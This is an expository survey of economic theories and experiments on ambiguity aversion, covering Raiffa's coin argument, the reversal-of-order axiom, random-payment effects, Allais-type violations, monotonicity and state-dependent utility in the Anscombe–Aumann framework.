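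Comparing the two urns also affects how people price them. Fox and Tversky found in 1995 that the preference for known chances shrank or disappeared when separate groups priced the known and unknown urns. Halevy suggests that this may be because people have little idea what any single bet is worth and name a fairly arbitrary price, but still know which of two bets they prefer. If so, having separate groups price the urns would miss a preference that people really have.

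There is less evidence on whether individuals keep the same attitude over time. Wu and colleagues measured everyone twice in a session of about 100 minutes, with different objects and a larger prize the second time. The correlation between the two measurements was 0.77 for unknown envelopes and 0.68 for share prices, which is high for this kind of measure but doesn't show whether the attitude would last a week. Higher stakes don't seem to eliminate the attitude. In Vancouver, the unknown urn's average price was 17% below the known urn's when the prize was $2, and 20% below when it was $20.

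Wu and colleagues also found that people were about as averse to the share-price bets as to the envelopes, and that those who disliked one tended to dislike the other. This gives some support to the economists whom Epstein criticised for using attitudes measured on urns to explain share prices. However, small bets on one company's shares are only limited evidence of how a market behaves.

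## Whether the wheel turns before or after the race

Random payment can hide ambiguity aversion for a reason that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave in a 1961 argument against Ellsberg. Raiffa held that anyone with a fair coin can bet on the unknown urn at known odds. The person tosses the coin and bets on red if it lands heads, or on black if it lands tails. Whichever color is drawn, the coin had a one-half chance of picking it, so the chance of winning $100 is one half whatever the urn contains. The known urn offers the same chance, so Raiffa saw no good reason to prefer it.

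We can set the argument out in steps:

1. The person may bet on either colour from the unknown urn.
2. The person will keep to the bet that the coin selects.
3. Whichever colour the ball has, this plan wins with chance one half.
4. A plan that wins with chance one half for either colour is as good as a bet on the known urn, even if the coin lands before anyone draws the ball.
5. So the unknown urn, with a free choice of colour, is at least as good as the known urn.

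The third step is arithmetic. The fourth needs reversal of order, the axiom that spinning the wheel before the race is as good as spinning it after. If the person tosses the coin after the draw, the plan is the act [0.5, 0.5], but if they toss it before, they still go into the draw with an unknown chance of winning.

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, disputes the first two steps as well. Ellsberg never let people choose both a colour and an urn. When he asked which urn they would rather draw from for a bet on red, they couldn't bet on black instead, so they couldn't use a coin to choose the colour. And a person who slightly prefers to bet on red may do so even if the coin lands tails.

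### Two values for one toss

Take again the person who judges every bet by the worst probability of red between 0.3 and 0.7. There are two ways to value Raiffa's plan:

- **Coin first.** After heads the person holds a bet on red, worth 0.3, and after tails a bet on black, also worth 0.3. The plan is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3.
- **Ball first.** The chance of winning is 0.5 if the ball is red and 0.5 if it is black. The worst case is 0.5, so the plan is worth 0.5.

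The values differ because valuing the bets separately lets the person fear few red balls after heads and many after tails. If we apply the coin's chances within each state, both bets use the same probability of red, so any change in it that lowers the value of one bet raises the value of the other by the same amount.

An expected-utility maximiser assigns red a single probability, p. If the coin comes first, the plan is worth 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p), which is 0.5. If the ball comes first, it is worth p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × 0.5, which is also 0.5. Anscombe and Aumann could therefore assume reversal of order without requiring anything unusual of the people their theorem describes.

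For someone averse to ambiguity, both values have an awkward consequence. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, prove that such a person can't satisfy three plausible principles at once. A known 0.4 chance of $100 shows the conflict:

- If an option is better than every bet that a coin might select, it is better than the toss. The 0.4 chance is better than a bet on red and better than a bet on black, so it is better than the plan.
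- By reversal of order, the plan is as good as the act [0.5, 0.5].
- An act with a better chance in every state is better. So [0.5, 0.5] is better than a 0.4 chance, and the plan is too.

Someone who values the plan at 0.3 gives up reversal of order, as in Seo's theory, and will swap the plan for the 0.4 chance even though the plan has a higher chance of winning whichever ball comes out. Someone who values it at 0.5 gives up the first principle, and will refuse the 0.4 chance before the toss but want it afterwards, whichever side the coin lands on.

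### A weight between the two values

Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, lets people differ on this. He calls a toss before the state is settled *ex-ante* randomization and a toss afterwards *ex-post* randomization, and he replaces reversal of order with a weaker axiom. To see what it weakens, compare Raiffa's plan with a coin that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, whatever the ball:

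| | Chance of $100 if red / if black | Average value of what the coin selects |
|---|---|---|
| Coin chooses a bet on red or on black | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Coin chooses $100 or nothing | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 |

Reversal of order implies that the two tosses are equally good, because they agree in the first column. Saito's *indifference axiom* applies only when two tosses are equally good by both columns, so it allows the person to prefer the second toss, which involves no ambiguity.

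He combines this axiom with Gilboa and Schmeidler's, applied separately to early and late tosses, and shows that the value of an early toss is then

δ × (its value ball first) + (1 − δ) × (its value coin first),

where δ is a fixed number for each person. Raiffa's plan is worth 0.5δ + 0.3(1 − δ), or 0.3 + 0.2δ. With δ = 1 the person satisfies reversal of order and the plan is worth 0.5. With δ = 0 the coin does nothing for them, and with δ = 0.5 the plan is worth 0.4.

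In this version δ can also be negative, which makes the plan worth less than either bet alone. Saito needed negative values to fit an experiment by Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler. Of their 35 ambiguity-averse subjects, 6 liked having a coin choose their colour, 17 were indifferent and 12 disliked it. Neither way of valuing the plan predicts the 12. These results are weak evidence, though, because Dominiak and Schnedler paid for every decision, with prizes of about ten cents. Baillon et al. point out that a subject who thought about all the decisions together already had perfect insurance.

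People can also toss a coin in their heads, where no observer can see it. Saito's later paper therefore starts from preferences between *sets* of bets from which the person will choose afterwards. He interprets δ, which lies between 0 and 1, as the person's degree of belief that randomizing removes the effects of uncertainty. An observer can find δ by offering the set "a bet on red or a bet on black, as you like". If the person finds this set as good as a known 0.36 chance of winning, then 0.3 + 0.2δ = 0.36, so δ is 0.3.

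The theory has a consequence for measurement. Suppose we ask how much of the known urn's 0.5 chance a person would give up rather than bet on the unknown urn. If the experimenter fixes the colour, the answer is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If the person may choose the colour, it is

(1 − δ) × (highest probability of red − lowest probability of red) / 2,

or 0.2 × (1 − δ). Someone with δ = 1 would give up nothing and look neutral to ambiguity. Two people can even come out in the wrong order. A person who considers only probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, but has δ = 0, would give up 0.1. A person who considers 0.3 to 0.7, with δ = 0.75, would give up 0.05.

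### A theory with the wheel first

Raiffa's plan pays $100 in two of the four combinations of coin and ball:

| | Red ball | Black ball |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $100 | $0 |
| Tails | $0 | $100 |

We have read this table by rows, with a coin flip determining which of two ambiguous bets the person holds. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, point out that we can also read it by columns. The ball drawn from the unknown urn then determines which of two bets with known chances the person holds, a bet on heads if the ball is red or a bet on tails if it is black. Although the two arrangements are the same bet, someone who dislikes ambiguity could reasonably like the first because it makes an ambiguous bet safer and dislike the second because it makes a safe bet ambiguous.

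In Fishburn's version, the bet is the same act as a plain bet on heads, so nobody can prefer the plain bet. Monet and Vergopoulos find this too restrictive and build a theory in which the coin always comes first. They apply a form of Savage's sure-thing principle to the coin but not to the urn, and they derive the coin's probabilities from preferences instead of taking them as given. For each result of the coin, the person values what remains by Schmeidler's formula, with a capacity on the race, and then averages these values over the coin with ordinary probabilities. They call this *expected Choquet utility*. In Schmeidler's own theory, the two steps come in the opposite order.

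With a capacity of 0.3 for each colour, the bets have these values:

| | Schmeidler | Monet and Vergopoulos |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bet on red | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bet on heads-and-red or tails-and-black | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two theories agree about any bet that depends on the coin alone or the urn alone. They disagree about the third row because a person who faces the ambiguity after the coin has landed can't use the coin as a hedge. If the capacity is convex, putting the wheel first makes the person at least as averse to ambiguity as putting it second. This could matter in markets. Under Schmeidler's theory, someone whose utility is linear in money would be willing to buy or sell the bet in the third row at $50. Under Monet and Vergopoulos's theory, they would buy it for at most $30 and sell it for at least $70, so they wouldn't trade at prices in between.

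Monet and Vergopoulos regard their order and the reverse as equally plausible, since many decisions give no information about which uncertainty resolves first. They concede that their theory rules out a liking for Raiffa's coin, just as Schmeidler's rules out a dislike of letting the urn choose. A theory without a fixed order could allow both, but it would be hard to express in it that the coin and the urn are unrelated. Requiring that learning the result of either one never change preferences about the other would rule out Ellsberg's choices. Fixing an order lets the theorist impose this requirement in only one direction.

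### Mixed strategies and commitment

Game theorists have long let players randomise their choices, as Raiffa did with a coin. In a *mixed strategy*, a player chooses a move at random, with probabilities the player sets. In a game where the opponent picks red or black and the player wins by naming the same colour, always naming red guarantees nothing, because the opponent may have picked black. But naming each colour with probability 0.5 guarantees a 0.5 chance of winning.

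Battigalli and colleagues turn such a random choice into an Anscombe–Aumann act by treating the opponent's moves as the states. This seems to move the randomness from before the state to after it. They say the order doesn't matter if the player is committed, meaning that the player can't change the move once the device has picked it. A committed player receives the same prizes with the same chances in either order.

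Commitment repairs the second step of Raiffa's argument, since a person who can't switch bets can't ignore the coin, but it doesn't by itself repair the fourth. Someone bound to the coin's choice may still look ahead to the two bets it could select, find each worth 0.3, and value the plan at 0.3 too. Battigalli and his co-authors rule this out with their assumption that people are indifferent between random choices with the same chances in every state. For an early coin, this assumption serves the same purpose as reversal of order.

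They accept Raiffa's claim that the plan is as good as the known urn but deny that it counts against Ellsberg. The plan is worth 0.5 to the cautious person, but a bet on red alone is still worth 0.3. Ellsberg described a preference for the known urn over a bet on one given colour, and Raiffa's coin does not change that preference. They think randomizing is valuable because the single bets are worse.

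The choice between the two orders changes the predictions in games. Saito notes that Peter Klibanoff and Kin Chung Lo, both in 1996, studied cautious players for whom mixing is a full hedge. Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey, in 2000, studied players for whom it is no hedge. Each assumption can give implausibly extreme predictions in some games, and Saito takes this as a reason to allow values of δ between 0 and 1.

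### How random payment hides ambiguity aversion

When an experimenter asks several questions and pays for one of them at random, the random selection plays the role of Raiffa's coin. The experimenter also commits subjects to their answers, since nobody can change an answer after the selection.

Baillon and his co-authors measured the effect with two bags, each holding two poker chips. The known bag held one red chip and one blue. Each chip in the unknown bag could be either colour. A correct bet on the known bag paid €10 and a correct bet on the unknown bag paid €10.20, so anyone who chose the known bag gave up a little money to avoid the ambiguity. They assigned people to three groups:

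- In the first, people picked a colour and then a bag, and made no other choice.
- In the second, people chose a bag for a bet on red and a bag for a bet on blue. Beforehand, a die had decided which of the two choices would count, and each person held the answer in a sealed envelope.
- In the third, people made the same two choices, but the roll of the die came at the end, after someone had drawn the chips.

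A person in the third group who chooses the unknown bag twice wins €10.20 if the die picks the question that matches the chip's colour. They therefore have an even chance of €10.20 whatever the bag contains, which is better than the even chance of €10 from choosing the known bag twice. Even someone who hates ambiguity should choose the unknown bag, provided that they think about both questions together.

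The theories' predictions differ for the second group. A person who values the toss first has no hedge there, because the envelope already contains one question, so they should choose the known bag as often as people in the first group do. A person who follows reversal of order should behave like people in the third group. A person who takes each question on its own should choose the known bag in all three groups.

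| | One choice | Die before | Die after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 84 | 87 | 87 |
| Always chose the known bag | 50% | 28.7% | 25.3% |

Random payment cut measured aversion by nearly half, and the timing of the die made no significant difference. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse people took each question on its own, while the other half combined the questions and followed reversal of order. Hardly anyone seemed to combine them and value the toss first, though the researchers had expected the envelopes to restore most of the aversion.

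People don't seem to have answered at random, although the figures are close to the 50% and 25% that random answers would produce. Random answers would also make the four possible pairs of choices equally common, but in the group with the late die, 35 people chose the unknown bag twice, 22 chose the known bag twice, 24 chose the known bag only for red, and 6 chose it only for blue. Two more groups, of 87 and 89 people, answered six questions instead of two, and the share of strictly averse people was about the same. The extra questions also showed that random payment mostly makes averse people look neutral or only weakly averse, and doesn't make them look as if they enjoy ambiguity.

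Other experiments that paid this way, such as the French one by Abdellaoui and colleagues, may therefore have underestimated ambiguity aversion. Asking each person only one question would fix this, but it is expensive and yields only a yes or no, not a degree of aversion. Without a further assumption, it also can't identify people who like ambiguity, because someone who picks red from the unknown bag may just believe that most of its chips are red.

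A follow-up with 215 people, which the pandemic cut short, varied when the experimenter filled the unknown bag. Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang argued in 2020 that this timing matters. A pessimist imagines that nature fills the bag in the worst way for them. If nature does so before the toss, no contents can be bad for both possible bets, so the coin is a hedge. But if the bag is filled after the toss, its contents can be bad for whichever bet the coin picked.

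On this account, random payment should not reduce measured aversion when the experimenter fills the bag after the random draw. Yet the share of averse people was still 11 percentage points lower with random payment than without it (p = 0.093), a drop of about a quarter, though this evidence is suggestive at best. The follow-up also tested whether people toss Raiffa's coin in their heads. If they did, filling the bag after they had chosen a colour should have made the mental toss useless and increased aversion, but there was no sign of this.

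### Direct tests of the order

Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2016), in *Hedging and Ambiguity*, tested reversal of order with a single decision per person. A bag held 24 marbles, each blue or yellow, in unknown proportion. Each person named a colour to bet on if a coin landed heads and a colour to bet on if it landed tails, for a prize of €5. Naming two different colours gives an even chance of winning, as in Raiffa's argument, while naming the same colour twice gives an ordinary ambiguous bet. In one group the draw came before the toss, and in another the toss came before the draw. In a third, the coin was tossed before anything else and kept hidden under a cup until people had decided. Each group had about 60 people.

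Roughly a third named different colours, and the share was much the same whether the marble or the coin came first (p = 0.80). It was slightly but not significantly lower with the hidden coin. The published version, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the reversal of order axiom* (Oechssler, Rau and Roomets, 2019), concludes that the axiom "seems to hold" and that few people hedge. With groups of this size, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points.

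The low rate of hedging is odd, since people choosing at random would have hedged half the time. The form may be part of the reason, because it listed blue first under both heads and tails. Far more people named blue twice than yellow twice, as we would expect if those who didn't care ticked the first box each time. Baillon and colleagues add that nobody had to pay to hedge, so we can't tell from the choices who wanted the hedge and who was indifferent.

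The result is also hard to read as support for Anscombe and Aumann, because a person who values the toss at 0.3 in both orders shows no effect of timing, just like a person who values it at 0.5 in both orders, as the framework requires. Monet and Vergopoulos suspect that many people give the same low value in both orders and treat the coin as if it came first, whatever the experimenter announces. They cite a 2021 experiment by Oechssler and Roomets that slightly raised the prizes on the hedged bets, so that these beat a plain bet on the coin whichever ball came out. About a third of the subjects still chose the plain bet.

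This reading fits the low rate of hedging in Heidelberg better than the results from the bags of poker chips. If everyone had valued the toss at 0.3, random payment would not have changed how many people chose the known bag, but it nearly halved that number.

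## What the framework assumes about lotteries, states and the wheel

Anscombe and Aumann assumed that people don't mind whether the wheel turns before or after the race. They also assumed that people follow expected utility when they know the chances, that they value the lottery in each state without regard to the other states, and that a prize is worth the same to them whichever horse wins. Critics have attacked each of these further assumptions, and some have rebuilt the theory without one of them.

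### Expected utility on the wheel

Allais's problem is the best-known evidence against expected utility for known chances. Imagine a wheel with 100 equal pockets and four gambles, with prizes in millions of dollars:

| | Pocket 1 | Pockets 2–11 | Pockets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Gamble C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. But they prefer D to C, because a 10% chance of winning is hardly worse than an 11% chance and the prize is five times as big. Independence rules out this combination of preferences. A and B pay the same as each other on pockets 12–100, and so do C and D, so only the first eleven pockets can matter. On those pockets, A is the same as C and B is the same as D.

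Trautmann and Wakker (2018), in *Making the Anscombe-Aumann approach to ambiguity suitable for descriptive applications*, call expected utility on the wheel an "ancillary" assumption. Most theories of ambiguity have kept it because it gives theorists a convenient way to mix acts, though it isn't about ambiguity. If the assumption is false, an observer can mistake an attitude to known chances for an attitude to unknown ones.

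Suppose a person thinks red and black equally likely in Ellsberg's unknown urn and treats it exactly like the half-red urn. This person is neutral to ambiguity, but values a chance p of $100 at p², weights prizes as in rank-dependent utility, and values $40 at 0.36. An observer who assumes expected utility on the wheel might proceed as follows:

1. The person is indifferent between $40 and a 0.6 chance of $100, since 0.6² = 0.36. The observer records a utility of 0.6 for $40.
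2. The observer offers an act that pays $100 on red and $40 on black. The person gives the better prize a weight of 0.5² = 0.25 and the worse prize the other 0.75, so the act is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.52. This is as good as a known 0.72 chance of $100.
3. The observer applies Schmeidler's formula and solves ν + (1 − ν) × 0.6 = 0.72, which gives red a capacity of 0.3. Swapping the prizes gives black a capacity of 0.3 too.

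These capacities are the same as those of the ambiguity-averse person in the earlier examples, but this person is not averse to ambiguity. The observer could have avoided the mistake by using matching chances, since the person finds a $100 bet on red exactly as good as a known 0.5 chance of $100.

An experiment suggests that the problem matters in practice. *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle* tested whether people violate Savage's theory less often once they have learned about the chances from data. If ambiguity caused the violations, they should have become rarer, but they did not. Theories that reduce to expected utility when there is no ambiguity can't explain this. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory can, because it allows people to depart from expected utility even when they know the chances. In this theory, people weight chances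 unevenly and treat losses differently from gains.

### Probabilities without expected utility

A person can violate expected utility on the wheel and still assign probabilities to the horses. Machina and Siniscalchi call people *probabilistically sophisticated* if they treat every act as a roulette lottery whose chances are their own probabilities, whatever rule they use to value roulette lotteries. The person who values p at p² is an example.

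Machina and Schmeidler's *Bayes Without Bernoulli* (1995) derives such probabilities in Anscombe and Aumann's setting. The title refers to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed expected utility in 1738. The paper's main axiom replaces independence and compares two horses at a time. Suppose a person finds the ticket on horse 1 exactly as good as a 0.625 chance of $100 if either horse 1 or horse 2 wins. The axiom then requires the person to be indifferent between any act [R₁, R₂, R₃] and the act that gives R₁ with chance 0.625 and R₂ with chance 0.375 if either of the first two horses wins, and R₃ if horse 3 wins.

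Comparing horse 3 with the other two together in the same way might give weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Two swaps then turn any act into a constant act that gives R₁ with chance 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, R₂ with chance 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3, and R₃ with chance 0.2. These chances are the person's probabilities for the horses. The remaining axioms require little more than a consistent ranking that favors higher chances of better prizes.

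People who satisfy these axioms can make Allais's choices but not Ellsberg's. Machina and Schmeidler therefore show that the wheel can measure belief without expected utility, but their theory doesn't help in studying ambiguity.

### Keeping away from certainty

Trautmann and Wakker wanted to keep the existing theories of ambiguity and test them on people who violate expected utility. They rely on a common finding that people violate it mostly when a chance is close to 0 or 1, as with the certain million in gamble A. In their method, each option on the wheel gives at least a 0.2 chance of the best prize and at least a 0.2 chance of the worst, and the options differ only in the remaining 0.6.

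Their experiment used this to find the loss that hurts each person as much as winning €10 pleases them. The best prize was €10 and the worst was a loss of €20. People chose between these two lotteries for different values of the loss L:

| | Win €10 | Nothing | Lose L | Lose €20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer lottery | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Riskier lottery | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If €10 has a utility of 10 and getting nothing has a utility of 0, an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent when L has a utility of −10.

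For any lottery, the same device gives a sure sum that the person considers equally good. An experimenter can therefore replace the lottery in each state of an Anscombe–Aumann act with its sure sum and show people only the simpler bet. Trautmann and Wakker imagine a "twin" who agrees with the real person about these simple bets and follows expected utility and monotonicity everywhere else. The existing theorems apply to the twin, who has the same attitude to ambiguity as the person.

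The method makes the lotteries longer and takes extra measurements. It also works only for people whose weights are roughly even in the middle of the range. The person who values p at p² would be indifferent at a loss with a utility of about −5.4, and the experimenter would record that utility as −10. Without the padding, the loss would have a utility of only −3.3, so the error would be larger.

Trautmann and Wakker then had 45 students at Tilburg University choose between Ellsberg's two urns, once for a bet on red and once for a bet on black. In one pair of choices the students could win €10, and in the other they could lose the amount L. On average, they chose the known urn 1.49 times out of two for gains and 1.20 times for losses. The students were clearly averse to ambiguity for gains, but their choices about losses were consistent with neutrality. The difference between gains and losses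 was significant at the 5% level. This is modest evidence from a small sample, but it agrees with many earlier studies.

Maxmin and Choquet expected utility can't accommodate this difference. Take two bets that pay 20 units of utility on a red ball and nothing otherwise, one on each urn. Mixing both equally with a sure 0 gives bets that pay 10 or 0, and mixing both equally with a sure −20 gives bets that pay 0 or −10. Under both theories, changing the constant act can't change which mixture is better, so someone who prefers the known urn for gains must also prefer it for losses. The smooth theory can accommodate the difference because φ can have a different shape below zero. Trautmann and Wakker's solution extends Schmeidler's theory to prospect theory, with one capacity for gains and another for losses.

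Others have concluded that the framework was never meant to describe how people choose. Trautmann and Wakker quote the economist David Kreps, who wrote in a 1988 textbook that reasoning from imaginary two-stage acts makes sense for deciding how one should choose but is "perhaps completely useless" for describing how people do.

### One state's lottery and the rest of the act

Monotonicity is hard to dispute when every state gives a sure sum of money, because it then means only that more money is better. Trautmann and Wakker point out that it is a much stronger assumption when the states give lotteries. The person's opinion of the lottery they would get if horse 1 wins can't depend on what they would get if another horse wins.

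The person who values p at p² and $40 at 0.36 breaks this rule. Suppose they give horse 1 a probability of 0.5:

| | Horse 1 wins | Another horse wins | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act E | $40 | $40 | 0.36 |
| Act F | Even chance of $100 | $40 | 0.24 |
| Act G | $40 | $100 | 0.52 |
| Act H | Even chance of $100 | $100 | 0.56 |

On its own, $40 is better than an even chance of $100, by 0.36 to 0.25. Monotonicity therefore requires E to be at least as good as F, and G to be at least as good as H. The person agrees about E and F but prefers H to G. They like the $40 largely because it is certain. The $40 makes the whole result of act E certain, but the result of act G still depends on the race.

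A defender of monotonicity can answer that this person will regret their choice. If they take H and horse 1 wins, they hold an even chance of $100, which they like less than $40. They will swap it for $40 if they can, which leaves them with G, the act they rejected. Machina (1989) replied to this kind of argument that the person may still care about the risk they have already run, in which case they won't want to swap. The argument works only if what might have happened in the other states no longer matters once the race is over, which is very close to monotonicity itself.

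In *An experimental test of the Anscombe-Aumann Monotonicity axiom*, Schneider and Schonger tested the axiom by adapting Allais's problem to a setting with both known and unknown chances. They ran one study with online workers in the United States, using a natural source of ambiguity, and another with European students, using an Ellsberg urn. In both, the most common pattern of choices violated monotonicity. The published version has three studies and reports frequent and systematic violations in the laboratory and online.

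Violations of this kind need not come from ambiguity. The person in the table assigns an ordinary probability to horse 1 and breaks monotonicity only because of how they value known chances. But the result counts against most theories of ambiguity as descriptions of behaviour, since those theories adopt monotonicity from Anscombe and Aumann.

### Whether a prize is worth the same in every state

If someone's matching chances for three horses are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Anscombe and Aumann take these numbers to be the person's beliefs. But suppose that money would be worth twice as much to this person if horse 1 won, because they have promised to pay for a party if it does. The same choices then fit different beliefs:

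| | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account: probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| First account: utility of $100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second account: probability | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.267 |
| Second account: utility of $100 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In both accounts, multiplying the probability by the utility gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Every act therefore has the same value in both, and no choice between acts can show whether the person's favourite is horse 1 or horse 2. There are infinitely many such accounts. Take any positive number a(s) for each state, and let A be the average of these numbers, weighted by the original probabilities P(s). The new probabilities and utilities

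Q(s) = P(s) × a(s) / A and uₛ(x) = u(x) × A / a(s)

leave the value of every act unchanged. The second account in the table uses a = 0.5 for horse 1 and 1 for the others. Monotonicity can't tell the accounts apart, because the person ranks lotteries the same way in every state in all of them.

Assuming that money has a constant value gives different probabilities depending on the currency. Suppose that by next year a dollar will be worth either 100 or 200 yen, and that a person is equally happy to be promised $1 in the first case or $1 in the second. If dollars have the same utility in both cases, each case has a probability of one half. But 100 yen is worth $1 in the first case and only 50 cents in the second, so the person values a promise of 100 yen twice as much in the first case. If yen have the same utility in both cases, the probabilities are therefore 2/3 and 1/3.

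Aumann put the problem to Savage in a private letter, which the economist Jacques Drèze later printed as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). The letter describes a Mr. Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) considers four ways her death might change what money means to him. Suppose Smith thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and would value money in proportion to its amount if she lived.

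- He might become more cautious, valuing money by its square root. He would then prefer an even chance of $100 to $40 if she lived, but prefer the $40 if she died.
- He might give up worldly things and prefer less money to more.
- He might be so devastated that no prize mattered to him. A bet that paid only if she died would be worthless, so his matching chance for her survival would be 1.
- He might enjoy every dollar half as much. His matching chance for her survival would then be 2/3.

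In the first two cases, Smith would rank lotteries differently depending on whether his wife lived. This violates monotonicity, so the observer would notice the problem. In the last two cases, Smith violates no axiom, and the observer gets Smith's belief wrong without noticing.

Savage replied that Aumann had described the prizes incompletely. Smith doesn't win "$50" but "$50 and my wife is alive" or "$50 and my wife is dead", and each of these can have a fixed utility. Baccelli objects that the theory would then need a ranking of impossible acts, such as one that gives "$50 and my wife is alive" even if she dies. Baccelli also objects that the axioms are supposed to test whether a prize's value depends on the state, and the new description rules this out by definition. Economists who study insurance regularly assume that the value of money to people depends on their health.

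Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed another solution, which asks Smith to rank imaginary lotteries over these fuller prizes. One might give "$100 and my wife is alive" with chance 0.7 and "nothing and my wife is dead" with chance 0.3. Because the lottery sets the chance of survival, Smith's own opinion of it doesn't affect his ranking, which shows only what money is worth to him in each case. If $100 is worth half as much to him after her death, the observer divides the matching chances of 2/3 and 1/3 by 1 and 1/2, gets 2/3 for both, and concludes that he thinks survival and death equally likely. This fails if Smith is devastated. His ranking would show that no prize matters to him after her death, so the observer would have to divide by zero and couldn't find his probability for her death.

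This solution gives up the idea that choices reveal beliefs. Nobody can offer Smith a choice between different chances of his wife's survival, so the observer has to rely on what he says. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond choices in this way. Some theorists avoid the problem by not separating belief from utility, since the product of the two is enough to predict which acts a person will choose, but then they can't use the wheel to measure belief.

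The problem doesn't depend on expected utility, because a capacity or a set of probabilities also explains choices only in combination with a utility function. Assuming that utility is the same in every state is reasonable for a bettor with small stakes and no interest in who owns the horses, but the bets themselves can't confirm it.

### Doing without given chances

Critics such as Krantz and his co-authors objected that the wheel's chances come from outside the theory. Some later versions keep the given chances but make weaker assumptions about the wheel, and others remove the given chances.

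Sarin and Wakker keep the wheel, but every bet in their version pays a definite prize. If a person's matching chances for three events are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they must be indifferent between an act that pays $100, $40 and nothing on those events and a lottery that gives the same prizes with those chances. Monotonicity across lotteries and the order of race and wheel don't come up. The theory doesn't need the race and the wheel to be independent, since no bet depends on both, but it still assumes expected utility on the wheel. Sarin and Wakker acknowledge that some readers will find their axioms too close to the conclusion, and offer an alternative based on a dominance condition.

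Bastianello and Vergopoulos combine the race with the wheel but use a single prize. Each state is a pair of a horse and a position of the wheel, and each bet either wins or loses in that state. Under their *dominance* axiom, two bets that are equally good given each horse are equally good overall. Under their *independence* axiom, which differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's, the person can replace a horse event with an equally good wheel event inside a larger bet. Since there is only one prize, the method doesn't involve utility, and people who make Allais's choices can satisfy both axioms as long as they multiply out the chances. Bastianello and Vergopoulos suggest the method to experimenters who want to measure probabilities, but it can't value an act with three different prizes.

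In 2003, Paolo Ghirardato and his co-authors showed how to build mixtures from preferences alone, with no wheel. They look for a prize whose utility is halfway between those of two others. Suppose $30 is halfway between $100 and nothing, and the person gives red a weight of 0.3 when it carries the better prize. To check that $30 is halfway, the observer takes three steps:

1. Find the sure sum that is as good as $100 on red and $30 on black. Its utility is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.
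2. Find the sure sum that is as good as $30 on red and nothing on black. Its utility is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.
3. Offer a bet that pays the first sum on red and the second on black. It is worth 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.3, the same as a bet that pays $100 on red and nothing on black.

The last two bets are equally good only if the middle prize is exactly halfway, whatever weight the person gives to red, so the observer doesn't need to know that weight. An equal mixture of two acts is then the act that pays, in each state, the prize halfway between theirs, so theorists can state Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion without mentioning chances. The method needs prizes that vary continuously, such as money, and it assumes that the person values two-prize bets in this way. It still assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state.

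Machina found something very like a wheel inside the race itself. In a 2004 paper he called events *almost objective* if nearly everyone must give them the same probability because of how finely they divide up the states. Suppose the winning time will be between 120 and 130 seconds. One bettor thinks a fast race more likely, with a probability density that falls steadily to zero at 130 seconds, and another thinks the reverse. They are asked to bet on whether the last digit of the time is even:

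| Time rounded down to | Bettor who expects a fast race | Bettor who expects a slow race |
|---|---|---|
| Whole seconds | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Tenths | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| Hundredths | 0.5005 | 0.4995 |

Although the bettors disagree about the race, they almost agree on the probability that the digit is even. In the limit, any smooth belief about the winning time makes that probability one half, even after the bettor learns that the race was fast. Machina's result also covers people who have no probabilities for the winning time, provided that their preferences change smoothly with the state. A real roulette wheel works similarly because a tiny change in the force of the spin changes the winning number. The method needs a continuous quantity such as time, so it can't be applied to just the names of three horses. It also fails for someone who suspects that the timekeeper favours even digits.

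### One curve for each source

The *source method* drops the two-stage structure. Mohammed Abdellaoui, Aurélien Baillon, Laetitia Placido and Peter Wakker set it out in 2011. A *source* is a group of events that arise in the same way, such as the possible draws from one urn or the possible temperatures in Paris tomorrow. The wheel is another source, and every bet pays a sure prize on each event.

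To find a person's probabilities for the temperature, the observer looks for a dividing point at which the person is equally willing to bet on "warmer" and "colder". Each event then has a probability of one half, and further divisions give quarters and eighths. The observer then finds how much weight each probability carries in the person's choices. For a bet that pays x on event E and a worse prize y otherwise, the value is

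w(P(E)) × u(x) + (1 − w(P(E))) × u(y),

where the curve w can be different for each source. Someone might have these weights for Ellsberg's urns:

| Probability of winning | Weight, known urn | Weight, unknown urn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

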